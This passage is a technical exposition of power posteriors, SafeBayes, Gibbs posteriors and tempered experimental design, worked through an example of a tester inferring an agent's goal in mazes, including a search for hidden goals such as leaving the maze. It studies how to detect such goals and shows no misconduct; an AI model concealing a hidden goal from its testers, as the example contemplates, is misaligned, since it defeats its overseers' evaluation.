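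Suppose the maze tester has seen two more cheese answers than corner answers, and the agent now heads for the corner. At power 1, the weight on "reach the cheese" is 94%, so the averaged loss is 0.94 × 2.32 + 0.06 × 0.32, or about 2.20 bits. At power 1/4, the weight is 67% and the loss is 1.66 bits. If the agent had taken the cheese path instead, the loss would have been 0.44 bits at power 1 and 0.99 bits at power 1/4. Over the whole series, power 1 therefore has the lower total loss only if its more confident belief was right often enough to make up for the times it was wrong.

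The averaged loss in step 3 is the tester's expected loss from drawing one goal at random from the posterior and predicting with that goal alone. A more obvious score would average the predictions first and then take the logarithm. If a posterior puts two thirds of its weight on "reach the cheese" and one third on the 60% agent, averaging first gives an expected loss of 0.97 bits, which is better than either candidate alone. Taking the logarithm first, as step 3 does, gives two thirds of 1.12 plus one third of 1.52, or 1.26 bits, which is worse than "reach the cheese" alone. Under the step 3 score, a blend can never have a lower expected loss than the best-fitting goal, so a posterior scores well only by putting its weight on candidates that are good individually.

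This is also why a tester cannot choose the power by marginal likelihood, the usual Bayesian way of setting an unknown quantity. A model's marginal likelihood is the probability it gives the data after averaging over the candidates. For the standard posterior, its negative logarithm is the sum of the log losses of the averaged predictions. Choosing the power by the same score favors hypercompression. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, it tended to select powers close to 1, where the posterior was at its worst. Putting a prior on the power and updating it by Bayes' rule gave essentially the same results.

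Grünwald and van Ommen also tested a second version, which scores the log loss at the posterior's average parameter values. This makes sense if the unknown is a number, such as the rate of cheese answers. A list of distinct goals has no average member, so only the averaged-loss version applies. Wu and Martin (2020) compared SafeBayes with three other rules in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* and found that the averaged-loss version also performed better in their examples.

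### The regression experiments

In their main experiments, Grünwald and van Ommen predicted an outcome from up to 50 or up to 100 input variables, of which only the first four mattered. A coin toss decided the type of each data point. On heads, all the inputs and the outcome were exactly zero. On tails, the outcome was a tenth of the sum of the first four inputs, plus random noise. The model contained the correct formula for predicting the outcome, but it wrongly assumed the same amount of noise at every point.

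The points at zero cause trouble, even though they lie exactly on the line the analysis should find, because each candidate has a single noise level for both kinds of point. The best-fitting candidate therefore predicts far too wide a spread of outcomes at zero. A blend of candidates with wrong coefficients can be much more precise there, and that advantage outweighs its bad predictions elsewhere.

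Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the results over 30 runs. Until about 100 data points, the squared error under standard Bayes was about three times that of the best candidate. The standard posterior also favored models with far too many inputs. It eventually recovered, but this took much longer with 100 possible inputs than with 50. In one run, by about the ninetieth point, the blended predictions had beaten the best-fitting candidate by a margin that would have had a probability below e^(−30) if the model and prior had been right.

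After 100 data points, SafeBayes chose a power close to 0.4 in most runs. It soon identified the right number of inputs, and raising the number of possible inputs from 50 to 100 hardly affected it. It needed about twice as many data points to reach a given error as in a parallel experiment with a correct model. No method could be expected to do much better, since half the points carried almost no information. Cross-validation and two common model selection criteria, AIC and BIC, had severe problems with the same misspecified data. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was slightly worse than standard Bayes.

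Another experiment fixed the number of inputs at 50, which made choosing the power equivalent to choosing how strongly to shrink the coefficients towards zero. Setting this strength by marginal likelihood, a standard and competitive technique, failed badly here when the model was wrong.

Grünwald and van Ommen describe their setup as "admittedly very 'evilly chosen'", and they think an analyst would probably notice this kind of misspecification. When they gave the easy points a little random spread, the same problems appeared on a smaller scale. There is less evidence from real data. Grünwald and van Ommen report that De Heide found SafeBayes substantially better than standard Bayes on temperatures at Seattle airport and on air pollution in London. In an earlier thesis, Jansen found standard Bayes somewhat better on most of the data sets tested, but used a hybrid of two versions of SafeBayes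 that also did poorly on the artificial data. The experiments show that full power can go badly wrong in an ordinary regression model, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

### What the theorem guarantees

Grünwald proved in 2012 that, with enough data, SafeBayes produces a belief concentrated on the best-fitting candidate. The theorem requires independent observations from one fixed distribution, a prior that gives enough weight to candidates near the best one, and a limit on how much the probabilities under any two candidates can differ. It applies to the average of the posteriors calculated after each observation, rather than the final posterior that a tester would normally report.

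For a finite list of goals, two of these requirements are easy to meet. The prior only has to give the best-fitting goal a positive probability, and the allowance for slips keeps every likelihood ratio in the maze example between 1/4 and 4. In regression with normally distributed noise, the ratios are unbounded, so the theorem does not cover Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments. They suspect that the averaging over posteriors is needed only for the proof. In the experiments, averaging improved standard Bayes, but not enough to make it competitive, and it smoothed the results of SafeBayes without clearly improving them.

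Grünwald and Mehta later proved convergence at any power below the critical one without a limit on the ratios, but their result gives no method for finding such a power. Grünwald and van Ommen, in *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”*, accept that relying on SafeBayes outside the theorem's conditions "requires a leap of faith". They also note the practical drawback that the chosen power depends on the order of the observations, even when that order is meaningless.

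### SafeBayes with two candidate goals

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees that the belief concentrates on the best-fitting goal, while a goal tester's problem may be that the belief concentrates too much. In the maze example, scoring well conflicts with avoiding that problem. With a weight w on "reach the cheese", the expected score for the 60% agent is 1.12w + 1.52(1 − w) bits per test, which falls as w rises. Lower scores are better, so the best strategy is to become certain of "reach the cheese" as soon as it is ahead.

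The expected totals follow from how often a random walk visits each surplus. Over an unlimited series of tests, a tester using the standard posterior loses on average 5.2 bits more than one who was certain of "reach the cheese" from the start. At the largest safe power, 0.29, the average extra loss is 6.9 bits. Based on expected score, SafeBayes therefore selects full power, and the tester again reaches odds of a million to one after fifty tests. The choice in any single series is erratic, because all powers score alike once their posteriors have settled on the same goal, and only the early answers separate them. For the agent that takes each path half the time, both goals have the same expected loss, so every power has the same expected score and the choice between them is due to chance.

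This is consistent with the theorem, because with two goals the standard posterior does settle on the one that fits better, and the theorem requires nothing more. SafeBayes lowers the power when full power keeps belief on poor candidates, as it did in the regressions. A tester would face a comparable situation with a long list of goals that included many elaborate ones that fit past behavior by luck.

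Grünwald and van Ommen also suggest using the chosen power as a diagnostic. If it is well below 1, they argue, something is wrong with the model and the analyst should look for ways to extend it. A goal tester could treat a low power as a reason to add candidates. But the signal is unreliable in both directions. In the maze example, a wrong list of candidates tends to get a power of 1. And when Grünwald and van Ommen ran regressions in which both the model and the prior were right, SafeBayes usually chose 1/2 or 1/4.

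### What remains true when the tests are chosen adaptively

An adaptive tester picks each maze based on the earlier answers, so the observations are not independent draws from one distribution. Grünwald and van Ommen call such data "potentially trickier", because one of the results their analysis relies on is not always available.

One part of the theory carries over to adaptive testing under two assumptions. The same goal must fit best on every test the tester might run, and the chosen power must satisfy the safe condition on each of those tests separately. The tempered likelihood ratio of a rival to the best-fitting goal starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by a new factor. The tester chooses the next test using only past answers, and the new factor has an expected value of at most 1 whichever test is chosen. The ratio is therefore a supermartingale, meaning that its expected value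 after the next test is never higher than its current value.

By Ville's inequality, a supermartingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has at most a 1/K chance of ever reaching K. In the maze example at power 0.29, the chance that the tempered odds ever favor "reach the corner" by 58 to one is therefore at most 1.7%, even if the tester runs tests forever and stops at whatever moment looks best. The standard posterior has no such guarantee. For the 60% agent, 1.7% is also the exact chance that the random walk ever reaches a corner surplus of ten.

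The argument extends to longer lists of goals, because the posterior odds against the best-fitting goal are a weighted sum of such ratios. With ten goals and an even prior, those odds start at nine to one, so the chance that the best-fitting goal's probability ever drops below 0.1% is at most 9/999, or about 0.9%. For any single rival, the limit holds even if the power changes as results come in, as long as it never exceeds the largest safe power. This is because a ratio that exceeds K at a lower power exceeds it by more at the largest safe power, and the inequality limits how often that happens.

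*Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (Dey, Martin and Williams, 2024) uses the same condition to build a test that remains valid whenever the analyst stops. At each observation, the analyst takes a candidate's loss and subtracts the loss of the estimate that best fitted the earlier data. The analyst then adds up these differences, multiplies the sum by the power and takes the exponential. Dey and colleagues prove that, for the best-fitting candidate, the result's expected value is at most 1 at any stopping point if the power is below the critical one. A goal tester could therefore discard every candidate whose value ever reaches 20, and the best-fitting goal would survive with a probability of at least 95%, however long testing continued. The proof assumes independent data from one distribution. Under the two assumptions above, however, its step-by-step argument also covers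 tests chosen using past answers, because the earlier estimate is fixed before each new answer arrives.

A goal can survive such a test and still describe the agent poorly. For the 60% agent, "reach the cheese" would nearly always survive, even though its prediction is off by twenty percentage points. The guarantee makes it unlikely that bad luck will eliminate the best-fitting goal, but it doesn't show that the right goal was among the candidates.

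Requiring the condition to hold on every test is also stricter than requiring it to hold on average. Suppose the agent takes the cheese path 80% of the time in half of the mazes and 55% of the time in the rest, while the two candidate goals predict rates of 80% and 20% in every maze. A tester who picks mazes at random sees an average rate of 67.5%, for which the largest safe power is 0.53. An adaptive tester might keep returning to the mazes where the rate is 55%. At a power of 0.53, the tempered ratio in favor of the worse goal would grow by an average of 20% per test, and only a power of 0.14 or less would be safe. If the agent preferred the corner in some mazes, "reach the corner" would fit best there, and no power above zero would satisfy the condition on every test.

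## Gibbs posteriors: scoring goals by a loss instead of a likelihood

A Gibbs posterior is the belief a tester reaches by scoring every candidate goal with a loss, a number for how badly the goal accounts for what the agent did, and moving weight towards the goals with low totals. Power posteriors and SafeBayes change only how much log loss counts. A Gibbs posterior can also replace log loss with something else. For two candidate goals the rule is:

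posterior odds = prior odds × exp(−η × (total loss of "cheese" − total loss of "corner"))

With log loss in natural logarithms, exp(−η × loss) is the probability of the data under the candidate, raised to the power η. The power posterior is therefore the Gibbs posterior for log loss, and η = 1 gives Bayes' rule. A simpler loss counts wrong predictions, adding one point to a candidate's loss whenever the agent does something other than the most likely act under that candidate.

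In the maze example, switching to the count changes only the scale of η. Each cheese answer adds one point to the loss of "reach the corner", and each corner answer adds one point to the loss of "reach the cheese", so the odds still depend only on the surplus of one answer over the other. The count reproduces Bayes' rule exactly when η = ln(4) (1.39), and the power posterior with exponent 0.29 when η = ln(1.5) (0.41). The choice of loss starts to matter when the candidate goals are not mirror images of each other.

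### The argument for the exponential form

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, argue that this is the right way to update a belief even if no candidate is true. They start from four premises:

1. The belief is about which candidate has the smallest average loss under the true behavior.
2. The updated belief minimizes the sum of two terms, one for misfit to the data and one for distance from the prior.
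3. The misfit of a belief is the average of the candidates' losses, weighted by the belief.
4. Losses add up over observations, and updating on two batches in turn gives the same belief as updating on both at once. Bissiri and colleagues call this coherence.

They prove that the distance from the prior must then be the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and that the best belief comes from multiplying each candidate's prior weight by exp(−loss) and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

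The exponential appears because it passes the coherence test. Two wrong predictions, each with a loss of one, multiply a candidate's weight by exp(−2) whether the tester takes them together or one at a time, because exp(−1) × exp(−1) = exp(−2). If the tester instead divided the weight by one plus the loss, the same two predictions would reduce it to a third when taken together but a quarter when taken one at a time.

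The first premise lets a tester hold a meaningful prior even when every candidate goal on the list is wrong. Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, point out that if the model is wrong, no candidate produced the data, so a prior over "the true candidate" has no meaning. Under the first premise, a prior of one half on "reach the cheese" means an even chance that this goal has the smaller average loss, not an even chance that the agent wants the cheese. The average is defined only for a fixed mix of tests, which an adaptive tester doesn't have.

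The second and third premises leave more room for doubt. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, show that average loss alone would never justify a spread-out belief, since putting all the weight on the candidate with the lowest loss always minimizes it. Any remaining uncertainty comes from the penalty for leaving the prior. The proof that this penalty must be the Kullback-Leibler divergence also assumes that it belongs to one family of divergences, as Nicholls, Lee and colleagues (2022) explain in *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference*. McAlinn and Takanashi reach the same divergence by requiring that unrelated subproblems not affect each other. They warn that nothing makes it the unique choice when the data are a dependent time series, which an agent that remembered earlier mazes would produce.

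Coherence excludes the coarsened posterior, which lowers the power as tests accumulate. With c = 10, fifty tests with a surplus of ten give odds of about 10 to one. Processing them as two batches of 25, each with a surplus of five, and using the first posterior as the second prior gives odds of about 52 to one. Nicholls and colleagues extend the theorem to some losses that depend on the current belief, provided the total loss doesn't depend on how the data are split. A fixed η with an additive loss still leads to certainty, as with power posteriors, so a tester who wants to stay uncertain when every listed goal is wrong has to give up coherence or change the objective.

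McAlinn and Takanashi also dispute that the result is a belief. They prove that it is one in the ordinary Bayesian sense only if the loss is minus the logarithm of some likelihood, up to scale and a term that doesn't depend on the candidate. Otherwise, they regard the weights as a rule for choosing among candidates at random, so odds of 58 to one would not be betting odds. The count meets this condition in a maze with two paths, where setting η = ln(4) is equivalent to giving the predicted path a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2.

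### Why the scale stays open

These premises don't determine η. If exp(−loss) is coherent, so is exp(−2 × loss), because doubling a loss gives another valid loss. When the model is correct, the probabilities set the scale of log loss, and η is 1. Holmes and Walker observe that this no longer holds when the model is wrong, because log loss is then one loss among others, with a free multiplier.

A count of errors has no natural scale. If one candidate goal makes ten more errors than another, its odds relative to the other fall by a factor of 2.7 at η = 0.1 and about 22,000 at η = 1. Bissiri and colleagues note that a single judgment about the strength of evidence would be enough to set η. For example, a tester who decides that one extra wrong prediction should halve a candidate's odds has set η to ln(2), or about 0.69.

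The same freedom rules out a standard way of comparing two lists of goals. A Bayesian would compare the average probability of the data under the goals on each list. The Gibbs counterpart is the average of exp(−η × loss) over the goals, and McAlinn and Takanashi show that it has no fixed value. Adding the same constant to every loss on one list multiplies that list's average without changing the odds between its goals, so either list can be made to score higher. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing how well the lists predict new observations instead.

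### How the loss changes the answer

With enough data, a Gibbs posterior concentrates on the candidate goal with the smallest expected loss. Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree (2025) explain in *Gibbs optimal design of experiments* that under log loss, this is the candidate closest to the true behavior in Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the loss counts errors instead, it is the candidate whose predictions are wrong least often, which can be a different goal.

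Suppose the tester lowers the probability of the corner path under "reach the cheese" to one in a million, and leaves "reach the corner" at 0.8 for the corner path and 0.2 for the cheese path. The agent then takes the cheese path in seven mazes and the corner path in one. The probability of these choices is about 0.000001 under "reach the cheese" and 0.2^7 × 0.8, or about 0.00001, under "reach the corner". Bayes' rule now favors "reach the corner" by 10 to one, although that goal predicted the wrong path in seven of the eight mazes. If the agent had taken the cheese path all eight times, the odds would have been 390,625 to one in favor of "reach the cheese".

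Tempering can't reverse this ranking. At η = 0.29, the odds still favor "reach the corner" by about two to one. Under the count, "reach the cheese" has a loss of one, from the unexpected act, and "reach the corner" has a loss of seven. At η = ln(4), the odds favor "reach the cheese" by 4,096 to one.

More data would not make the two losses agree. In the long run, log loss favors "reach the corner" for any agent that takes the cheese path less than about 89% of the time, because rare, enormous penalties outweigh frequent small ones. The count favors "reach the cheese" for any agent that takes the cheese path more than 50% of the time.

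One in a million was a terrible estimate, and log loss penalizes it heavily. But a tester who wrote it down probably meant only that the agent nearly always goes for the cheese, and would not want to reject the whole hypothesis over a careless number. The count has the opposite weakness because it ignores the probabilities. A candidate that gives the cheese path 60% and one that gives it 99% make the same prediction in every maze, so the odds between them never change, even if the agent's true rate is 60%.

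The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a candidate gave the cheese path and the outcome, written as 1 for cheese and 0 for corner. It is a compromise because it never exceeds 1, but predicting the true probability still gives the lowest average score. For the 60% agent, a prediction of 60% scores 0.24 on average, one of 80% scores 0.28 and one of 99% scores 0.39. Over the series of eight mazes, "reach the cheese" scores a total of 1.00 and "reach the corner" 4.52.

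### Robust losses and discrete choices

Statisticians call a loss robust if a few strange observations can't dominate the result. Barlas and colleagues, who also use the loss to choose the tests, rely mainly on weighted score matching, which is designed for continuous measurements. Ordinary score matching compares the slope of a candidate's log density at each observation with the slope of the true one. A mathematical rearrangement makes the loss computable without knowing the true density. The weighted version multiplies the difference in slopes by

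η ÷ √(1 + (distance from the expected value ÷ c)²)

and squares the product. An observation three times c away from the expected value therefore counts one tenth as much as one at the center.

One earlier proposal sets c to the standard deviation of the current predictions. Barlas and colleagues found that when data are scarce, as in adaptive testing, the predictions can become narrow before their center is right, and the method then treats ordinary observations as outliers. They instead reduce c gradually, on a schedule chosen in advance.

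Score matching doesn't apply directly to an agent choosing between two paths, because the choice is discrete and the likelihood has no slope with respect to it. Barlas and colleagues had a similar problem inferring an agent's preferences from its choices between baskets of goods. The likelihood was not differentiable, so they used a power posterior.

*Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (Matsubara, Knoblauch and colleagues, 2022) introduces a discrete counterpart that replaces slopes with ratios between the probabilities of neighboring outcomes. The outcomes must have an order, as counts do, though two outcomes can serve as each other's neighbors. The method is designed to avoid a sum over all possible outcomes, which can be too large to compute, and doesn't protect against surprising observations. It squares the ratio of a neighbor's probability to that of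 the observed outcome, so it penalizes a nearly impossible act far more than log loss does. The table shows the loss a candidate receives from one observation in a two-path maze.

| Loss | Candidate gave the observed act 0.8 | Gave it 0.2 | Gave it one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, in bits | 0.32 | 2.32 | 19.9 |
| Count of wrong predictions | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
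| Discrete score matching | −7.9 | 15.5 | about a trillion |

For a broad class of continuous models, score matching also gives simple closed-form posteriors. Earlier divergences for discrete data did not give these, and *Conjugate Generalized Bayesian Inference for Discrete Doubly Intractable Problems* (2025) addresses that gap. A tester with a short list of goals has little need for closed forms, because they can calculate the odds with a few sums.

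Knoblauch and Vomfell (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Outcomes with the Total Variation Distance*, propose a robust loss for discrete outcomes, the sum of the absolute differences between the observed frequencies and a candidate's probabilities. If a share ε of the data comes from some other source, this distance changes by at most 2ε, however strange those observations are. In the series of eight mazes, the single corner answer raises the distance for "reach the cheese" from 0 to 0.25, while the distance for "reach the corner" is 1.35. Knoblauch and Vomfell report that their method predicts better than standard methods when the model is misspecified and equally well when it is right. They obtain their posterior by repeatedly reweighting the data and refitting the model, instead of using the exponential formula.

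This distance works best if the tester runs many comparable mazes and pools the results. With one run per maze and no pooling, the observed frequency is always 0 or 1, and the loss favors overconfident candidates. For the 60% agent, a candidate that predicts the cheese path with certainty then has an average distance of 0.80, while a candidate that predicts the true 60% has an average distance of 0.96.

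### When the rare act is the informative one

Limiting the loss from a surprising action also limits what the tester can learn from it. Suppose the candidate goals are "reach the cheese" and "get out of the maze". In ordinary mazes the exit is closed, and "get out" has led to three more wrong predictions than "reach the cheese", each of which moved the odds against it by a factor of 4. Then the tester opens the exit and the agent leaves. This had a probability of 0.99 under "get out" and one in a million under "reach the cheese".

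Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on "get out" by 990,000, putting it ahead by about 15,000 to one. Under the count at η = ln(4), the same act is worth one point, and "reach the cheese" stays ahead by 16 to one. The tester can't tell from a single observation whether the agent slipped or revealed its goal, but by choosing a loss with a low upper limit, the tester decides in advance to treat the act mostly as a slip. That makes sense for faulty sensor readings, but in a search for hidden goals, a rare act may be what the tests are meant to find.

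A milder option is to keep log loss but give every act a probability of at least 1% under every candidate. The agent's exit then multiplies the odds for "get out" by 99, which puts it ahead by about 1.5 to one. The tester can also repeat the test, which an analyst of old data usually can't. Under the count, two more exits would bring the odds to even and a third would put "get out" ahead. Odds of 16 to one for the cheese give little reason to repeat the test, so the tester has to order these runs because the exit was surprising.

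### Calibrating the spread

Even with a suitable loss, the width of a Gibbs posterior may not match the real uncertainty. Suppose the tester estimates how often the agent takes the cheese path, using squared error as the loss and a flat prior, and sees 60 cheese answers in 100 tests. With η = 1 and the rate written as a fraction, the posterior has a standard deviation of 7.1 percentage points. If the tester writes the rate as a percentage, every loss is 10,000 times as large and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.07 points. Across repeated sets of 100 tests, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 4.9 points.

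For squared error, one of the calibration rules proposed by Bissiri and colleagues sets η to 1 ÷ (2 × the variance of an observation). Here, with the rate written as a fraction, η is 2.08, which gives the posterior the right width. Frazier, Drovandi and Kohn (2023) explain in *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference* that, in general, the posterior's width depends on η and on how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. The estimate's real variation depends on that curvature and on how much the slope of the loss differs between observations. As with power posteriors, no single η can generally correct the width for several unknowns at once.

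Frazier and colleagues therefore build a new loss from the old one. At each parameter value, they square the average slope of the original loss, divide by an estimate of the slope's variance, and add a term for the size of that variance. The units cancel, so η = 1 is the natural choice, and the posterior in the example has a standard deviation of 4.9 points either way. They prove that the resulting intervals have correct coverage in large samples if the loss has a unique minimum. The method is not coherent, because the variance estimate uses all the data together.

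Matsubara and colleagues keep the original loss and adjust η. They resample the data many times, find the parameter value with the smallest loss each time, and choose the η that makes the posterior best match the spread of these values. In two simulations with 2,000 observations each and the same correctly specified model, this gave η = 1.91 for data that varied more than a standard count model allows and η = 0.46 for data that varied less. An η that suits one agent may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same loss.

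Both methods need a loss that varies smoothly with the unknown quantity. They could apply to a model like Brown and Young's, with one numerical score per object, but not to a list of separate goals, where the loss has no slope. Adaptive testing adds another problem because each test depends on earlier answers. Frazier and colleagues caution that dependent data may require a different variance estimate, and the resampling method treats the observations as interchangeable.

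## How tempering changes the value of a test

A tester uses the candidates' probabilities to choose a test as well as to interpret its result, so weakening the likelihood can also change which test looks best. To calculate expected information gain, the tester needs the current belief, the belief that would follow each possible outcome, and a weight for each outcome. The power can enter any of these, and the published methods differ in how far they carry it:

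1. The tester can temper only the current belief and forecast the next update with Bayes' rule at full weight. Barlas and colleagues include this combination in their experiments as a comparison.
2. The tester can also temper the forecast updates, but take the outcomes from an untempered distribution. Overstall and colleagues do this, with a distribution chosen separately from the candidates.
3. The tester can temper the outcome weights as well. The Gibbs information gain of Barlas and colleagues and the worst-case information gain of Abdulsamad and colleagues do this in different ways.

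The following table gives the value, in bits, of one more run at a decision square in the maze example, with a power of 0.29. In the last column, the tester has already run fifty tests and seen ten more cheese answers than corner answers.

| Where the power enters | Before any test | After fifty tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (Bayes' rule) | 0.28 | 0.000001 |
| Current belief | 0.28 | 0.020 |
| Current belief and forecast update | 0.15 | 0.010 |
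| Everywhere (Gibbs information gain) | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| Everywhere (worst-case information gain) | 0.09 | 0.006 |

The rows use different scales, so a tester should compare tests only within a row. Under a fixed rule such as "stop when a run is worth less than 0.01 bits", a tester would continue in the second row and stop in the fourth. But in each of the four tempered rows, the run after fifty tests is worth 6% or 7% as much as the first run, so a tester who stops at a set share of the first run's value would make much the same decisions in all four.

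### Tempering the current belief

The value of a test cannot exceed the entropy of the current belief. After fifty tests, that entropy is 0.12 bits for the power posterior and 0.00002 bits for the standard one. Tempering therefore raises the upper limit on a test's value by a factor of about 6,000. It also raises the value of an ordinary run by a factor of about 17,000.

With more than two candidates, tempering the belief can also change which test comes first. Suppose the list has a third goal, "leave the maze". After an even prior and some tests, Bayes' rule favors "reach the cheese" over "reach the corner" by 1,024 to one, and over "leave the maze" by only 4 to one. The tester can now choose between two mazes:

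- In one, the cheese and an open exit lie along the same path. The agent takes that path with a probability of 0.95 under either of those goals and 0.05 under "reach the corner".
- In the other, the cheese and the corner lie along the same path. The agent takes it with a probability of 0.7 under either of those goals and 0.3 under "leave the maze".

Under the standard posterior, the maze that tests for the corner is worth 0.003 bits and the one that tests for the exit is worth 0.08, so the tester ignores the corner. At a power of 0.3, the odds shrink to 8 to one and 1.5 to one. The two mazes are then worth 0.22 and 0.11 bits, so the tester chooses the corner maze and checks a rival that the standard posterior had almost eliminated. This wastes a run if the odds of 1,024 to one were justified, but it may correct a serious mistake if they came from a wrong list of candidates.

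If the tester tempers only the current belief, the forecast of a test's value won't match the update the tester will actually make. Before any test, the belief is even, so tempering doesn't change it, and the first run still appears to be worth 0.28 bits. That figure assumes the answer will move the belief to 80:20. A tester who updates with a power of 0.29 will move it only to 60:40, a divergence of 0.03 bits from the even belief.

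### Taking the outcomes from a separate distribution

The standard calculation draws the possible outcomes from the candidates, which assumes that one of them is right. To avoid this assumption, Overstall and colleagues draw outcomes from what they call a designer distribution, which should be flexible enough to come closer to the real behavior than the candidates do. It need not be useful for inference, because nobody will fit it to the results.

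In one example, an analyst runs an experiment to learn how a response depends on one variable. The analyst plans to fit a simple curve, but chooses the experiment using a model in which every setting of the variable has its own unrelated average response. That model can represent almost any relationship, and the analyst would learn nothing about the curve from it. For the maze agent, the equivalent model would have a separate, unknown rate of taking the cheese path in every maze.

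The value of a test then comes from a simulation:

1. Draw a behavior from the designer distribution, for example an agent that takes the cheese path 60% of the time.
2. Find the candidate goal that best fits this behavior.
3. Draw an answer from the same behavior and update the belief with the Gibbs posterior.
4. Record the logarithm of the updated probability of the best-fitting goal, and average over many draws.

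Subtracting the logarithm of that goal's current probability turns the result into a gain. If the designer distribution is the tester's own model and the power is 1, this is the standard expected information gain.

The third row of the table uses the tester's own model with a power of 0.29. The tester expects the answer to point to the right goal 80% of the time, raising that goal's probability from 0.5 to 0.6. The other 20% of the time, the right goal's probability would fall to 0.4. The value of the test is 0.8 × log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.4/0.5), or 0.15 bits.

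Under a different designer distribution, a test can have negative value, which means it does harm. Suppose the tester thinks the agent follows one of the two goals, but only 60% of the time. At full power, an answer moves the belief to 80:20, and 40% of answers move it the wrong way. The value of the run is 0.6 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.2/0.5) = −0.12 bits. At a power of 0.29, it is +0.03 bits. The other criteria in the table can't reveal such harm, because they measure gain by divergences or averages that are never negative.

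The same calculation can also show that a power is too low. If the tester thinks every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the best-fitting goal predicts the answer correctly 75% of the time on average. The first run is then worth 0.18 bits at full power and 0.12 bits at a power of 0.29.

Overstall and colleagues also found that the way the power, or weight on the data, is set can affect the choice of tests. In an example with three variables and 16 runs, they set the power from an estimate of the noise, which required repeating some runs exactly. Their method chose ten distinct settings and used the other six runs for repeats. A standard design, which maximizes information under the assumed model, had 16 distinct settings. Repeats are useful here because they show how large the noise is even if the assumed curve is wrong. Similarly, a tester who runs the same maze several times learns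 how consistent the agent is, whatever its goal.

The weak point is the designer distribution. Barlas and colleagues object that experimenters often can't find a distribution they know to be close to the truth, and that the method lets them plan with one set of expectations and learn with another. For a goal tester, the second objection seems less serious than the first. A tester who knows that the list of goals is incomplete has good reason to expect behavior that no candidate predicts. The first objection still applies, because the tester has to say how likely each kind of behavior is.

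### The Gibbs information gain

Barlas and colleagues remove the inconsistency by using the loss for both purposes. For each possible outcome, the tester multiplies every goal's current probability by exp(−η × loss) and adds up the results. Dividing this sum by its total over all outcomes gives the outcome's weight:

weight of an outcome = (sum over goals of current probability × exp(−η × loss)) ÷ (the same sum, added up over all outcomes)

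The Gibbs information gain is the average divergence, under these weights, from the current belief to the Gibbs posterior. With log loss and η = 1, the weights are the ordinary predicted probabilities, and the Gibbs information gain equals the standard expected information gain.

Barlas and colleagues interpret the weights as how much the experimenter trusts each outcome to be informative about the unknown quantity, not in general as probabilities. If a robust loss treats an extreme reading as probable contamination, that reading should have little influence on where the experimenter measures next, even if extreme readings are common.

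Log loss with a power below 1 instead makes the weights more equal. If every candidate gives an act a probability of about 1%, its weight at a power of 0.3 is about 20%. Likely outcomes still count for more than unlikely ones, but by less than their probabilities imply. A tester using a power posterior therefore gives rare acts more weight when choosing a test, but updates less when one occurs.

At a decision square, a power of 0.29 turns the two goals' predictions of 80% and 20% into 60% and 40%. The Gibbs information gain therefore equals the standard gain of a maze with those milder predictions, which is the 0.03 bits in the table.

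If one goal makes a firmer prediction than the other, tempering with a power below 1 also shifts the implied belief toward the goal with the vaguer prediction. Suppose the first goal gives an act a probability of 0.7 and the second gives it 0. At a power of 0.3, the tempered probabilities under the first goal add up to 1.60 (0.90 for the act and 0.70 for its absence), while those under the second add up to 1. The weights therefore imply a belief of 61:39 in favor of the first goal, although the tester's belief is 50:50. Barlas and colleagues prove that the Gibbs information gain is the sum of the mutual information between goals and outcomes under the tempered weights and the divergence of this implied belief from the real one. In this example, the divergence contributes 0.04 bits of a total of 0.36. The tester would not learn those 0.04 bits from the agent, since they come only from tempering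 two unequal predictions.

Dividing the tempered outcome probabilities by their total also matters, because otherwise a test could score higher just for having more possible outcomes. At a power of 0.3, the tempered probabilities of ten equally likely outcomes add up to 5.0, and those of two add up to 1.6. Abdulsamad and colleagues point out that the first version of the Gibbs information gain did not normalize the outcome weights and that a later revision corrected this.

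### A game between the tester and nature

Abdulsamad and colleagues arrive at tempering by asking how much a tester would learn from a test if the model were wrong in the most damaging way. In their game, the tester chooses a test, possibly at random from several. An imaginary opponent called nature knows the tester's probabilities for each test, but not which test comes up. Nature then picks the true joint distribution of goals and outcomes so that the tester learns as little as possible.

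If nature were unrestricted, it could make the agent's behavior independent of its goal, and every test would be worthless. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of nature's distribution from the tester's model, averaged over the tests the tester might run, therefore can't exceed a fixed amount. Because the limit applies to the average, nature can distort the most informative tests heavily and leave uninformative ones unchanged.

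A standard method of constrained optimization turns the budget into a price β for each bit of divergence. For any one test, nature then minimizes

(what the tester can learn) + β × (divergence from the tester's model)

Here "what the tester can learn" is the largest expected improvement in log score over the current belief that any way of updating could achieve under nature's distribution. Abdulsamad and colleagues solve this exactly. Setting η = β/(1 + β), nature's best choice gives each combination of goal and outcome a probability proportional to

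current probability of the goal × (probability of the outcome under the goal)^η × r^(1 − η)

where r depends on the outcome but not on the goal. Once the tester has seen the outcome, the last factor is the same for every goal and cancels. What remains is the power posterior. A tester who prepares for this opponent should therefore update with the likelihood raised to η, and the power has a concrete meaning as the price of distortion. A price of 9 gives a power of 0.9, and a price of 3/7 gives 0.3. If distortion is cheap, the tester trusts the model less.

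The minimum that nature can reach is the worst-case information gain:

η ÷ (η − 1) × log₂ of the sum, over outcomes, of (average over goals of probability^η)^(1/η)

The average uses the tester's current belief as weights. Information theorists call this quantity Sibson's mutual information of order η.

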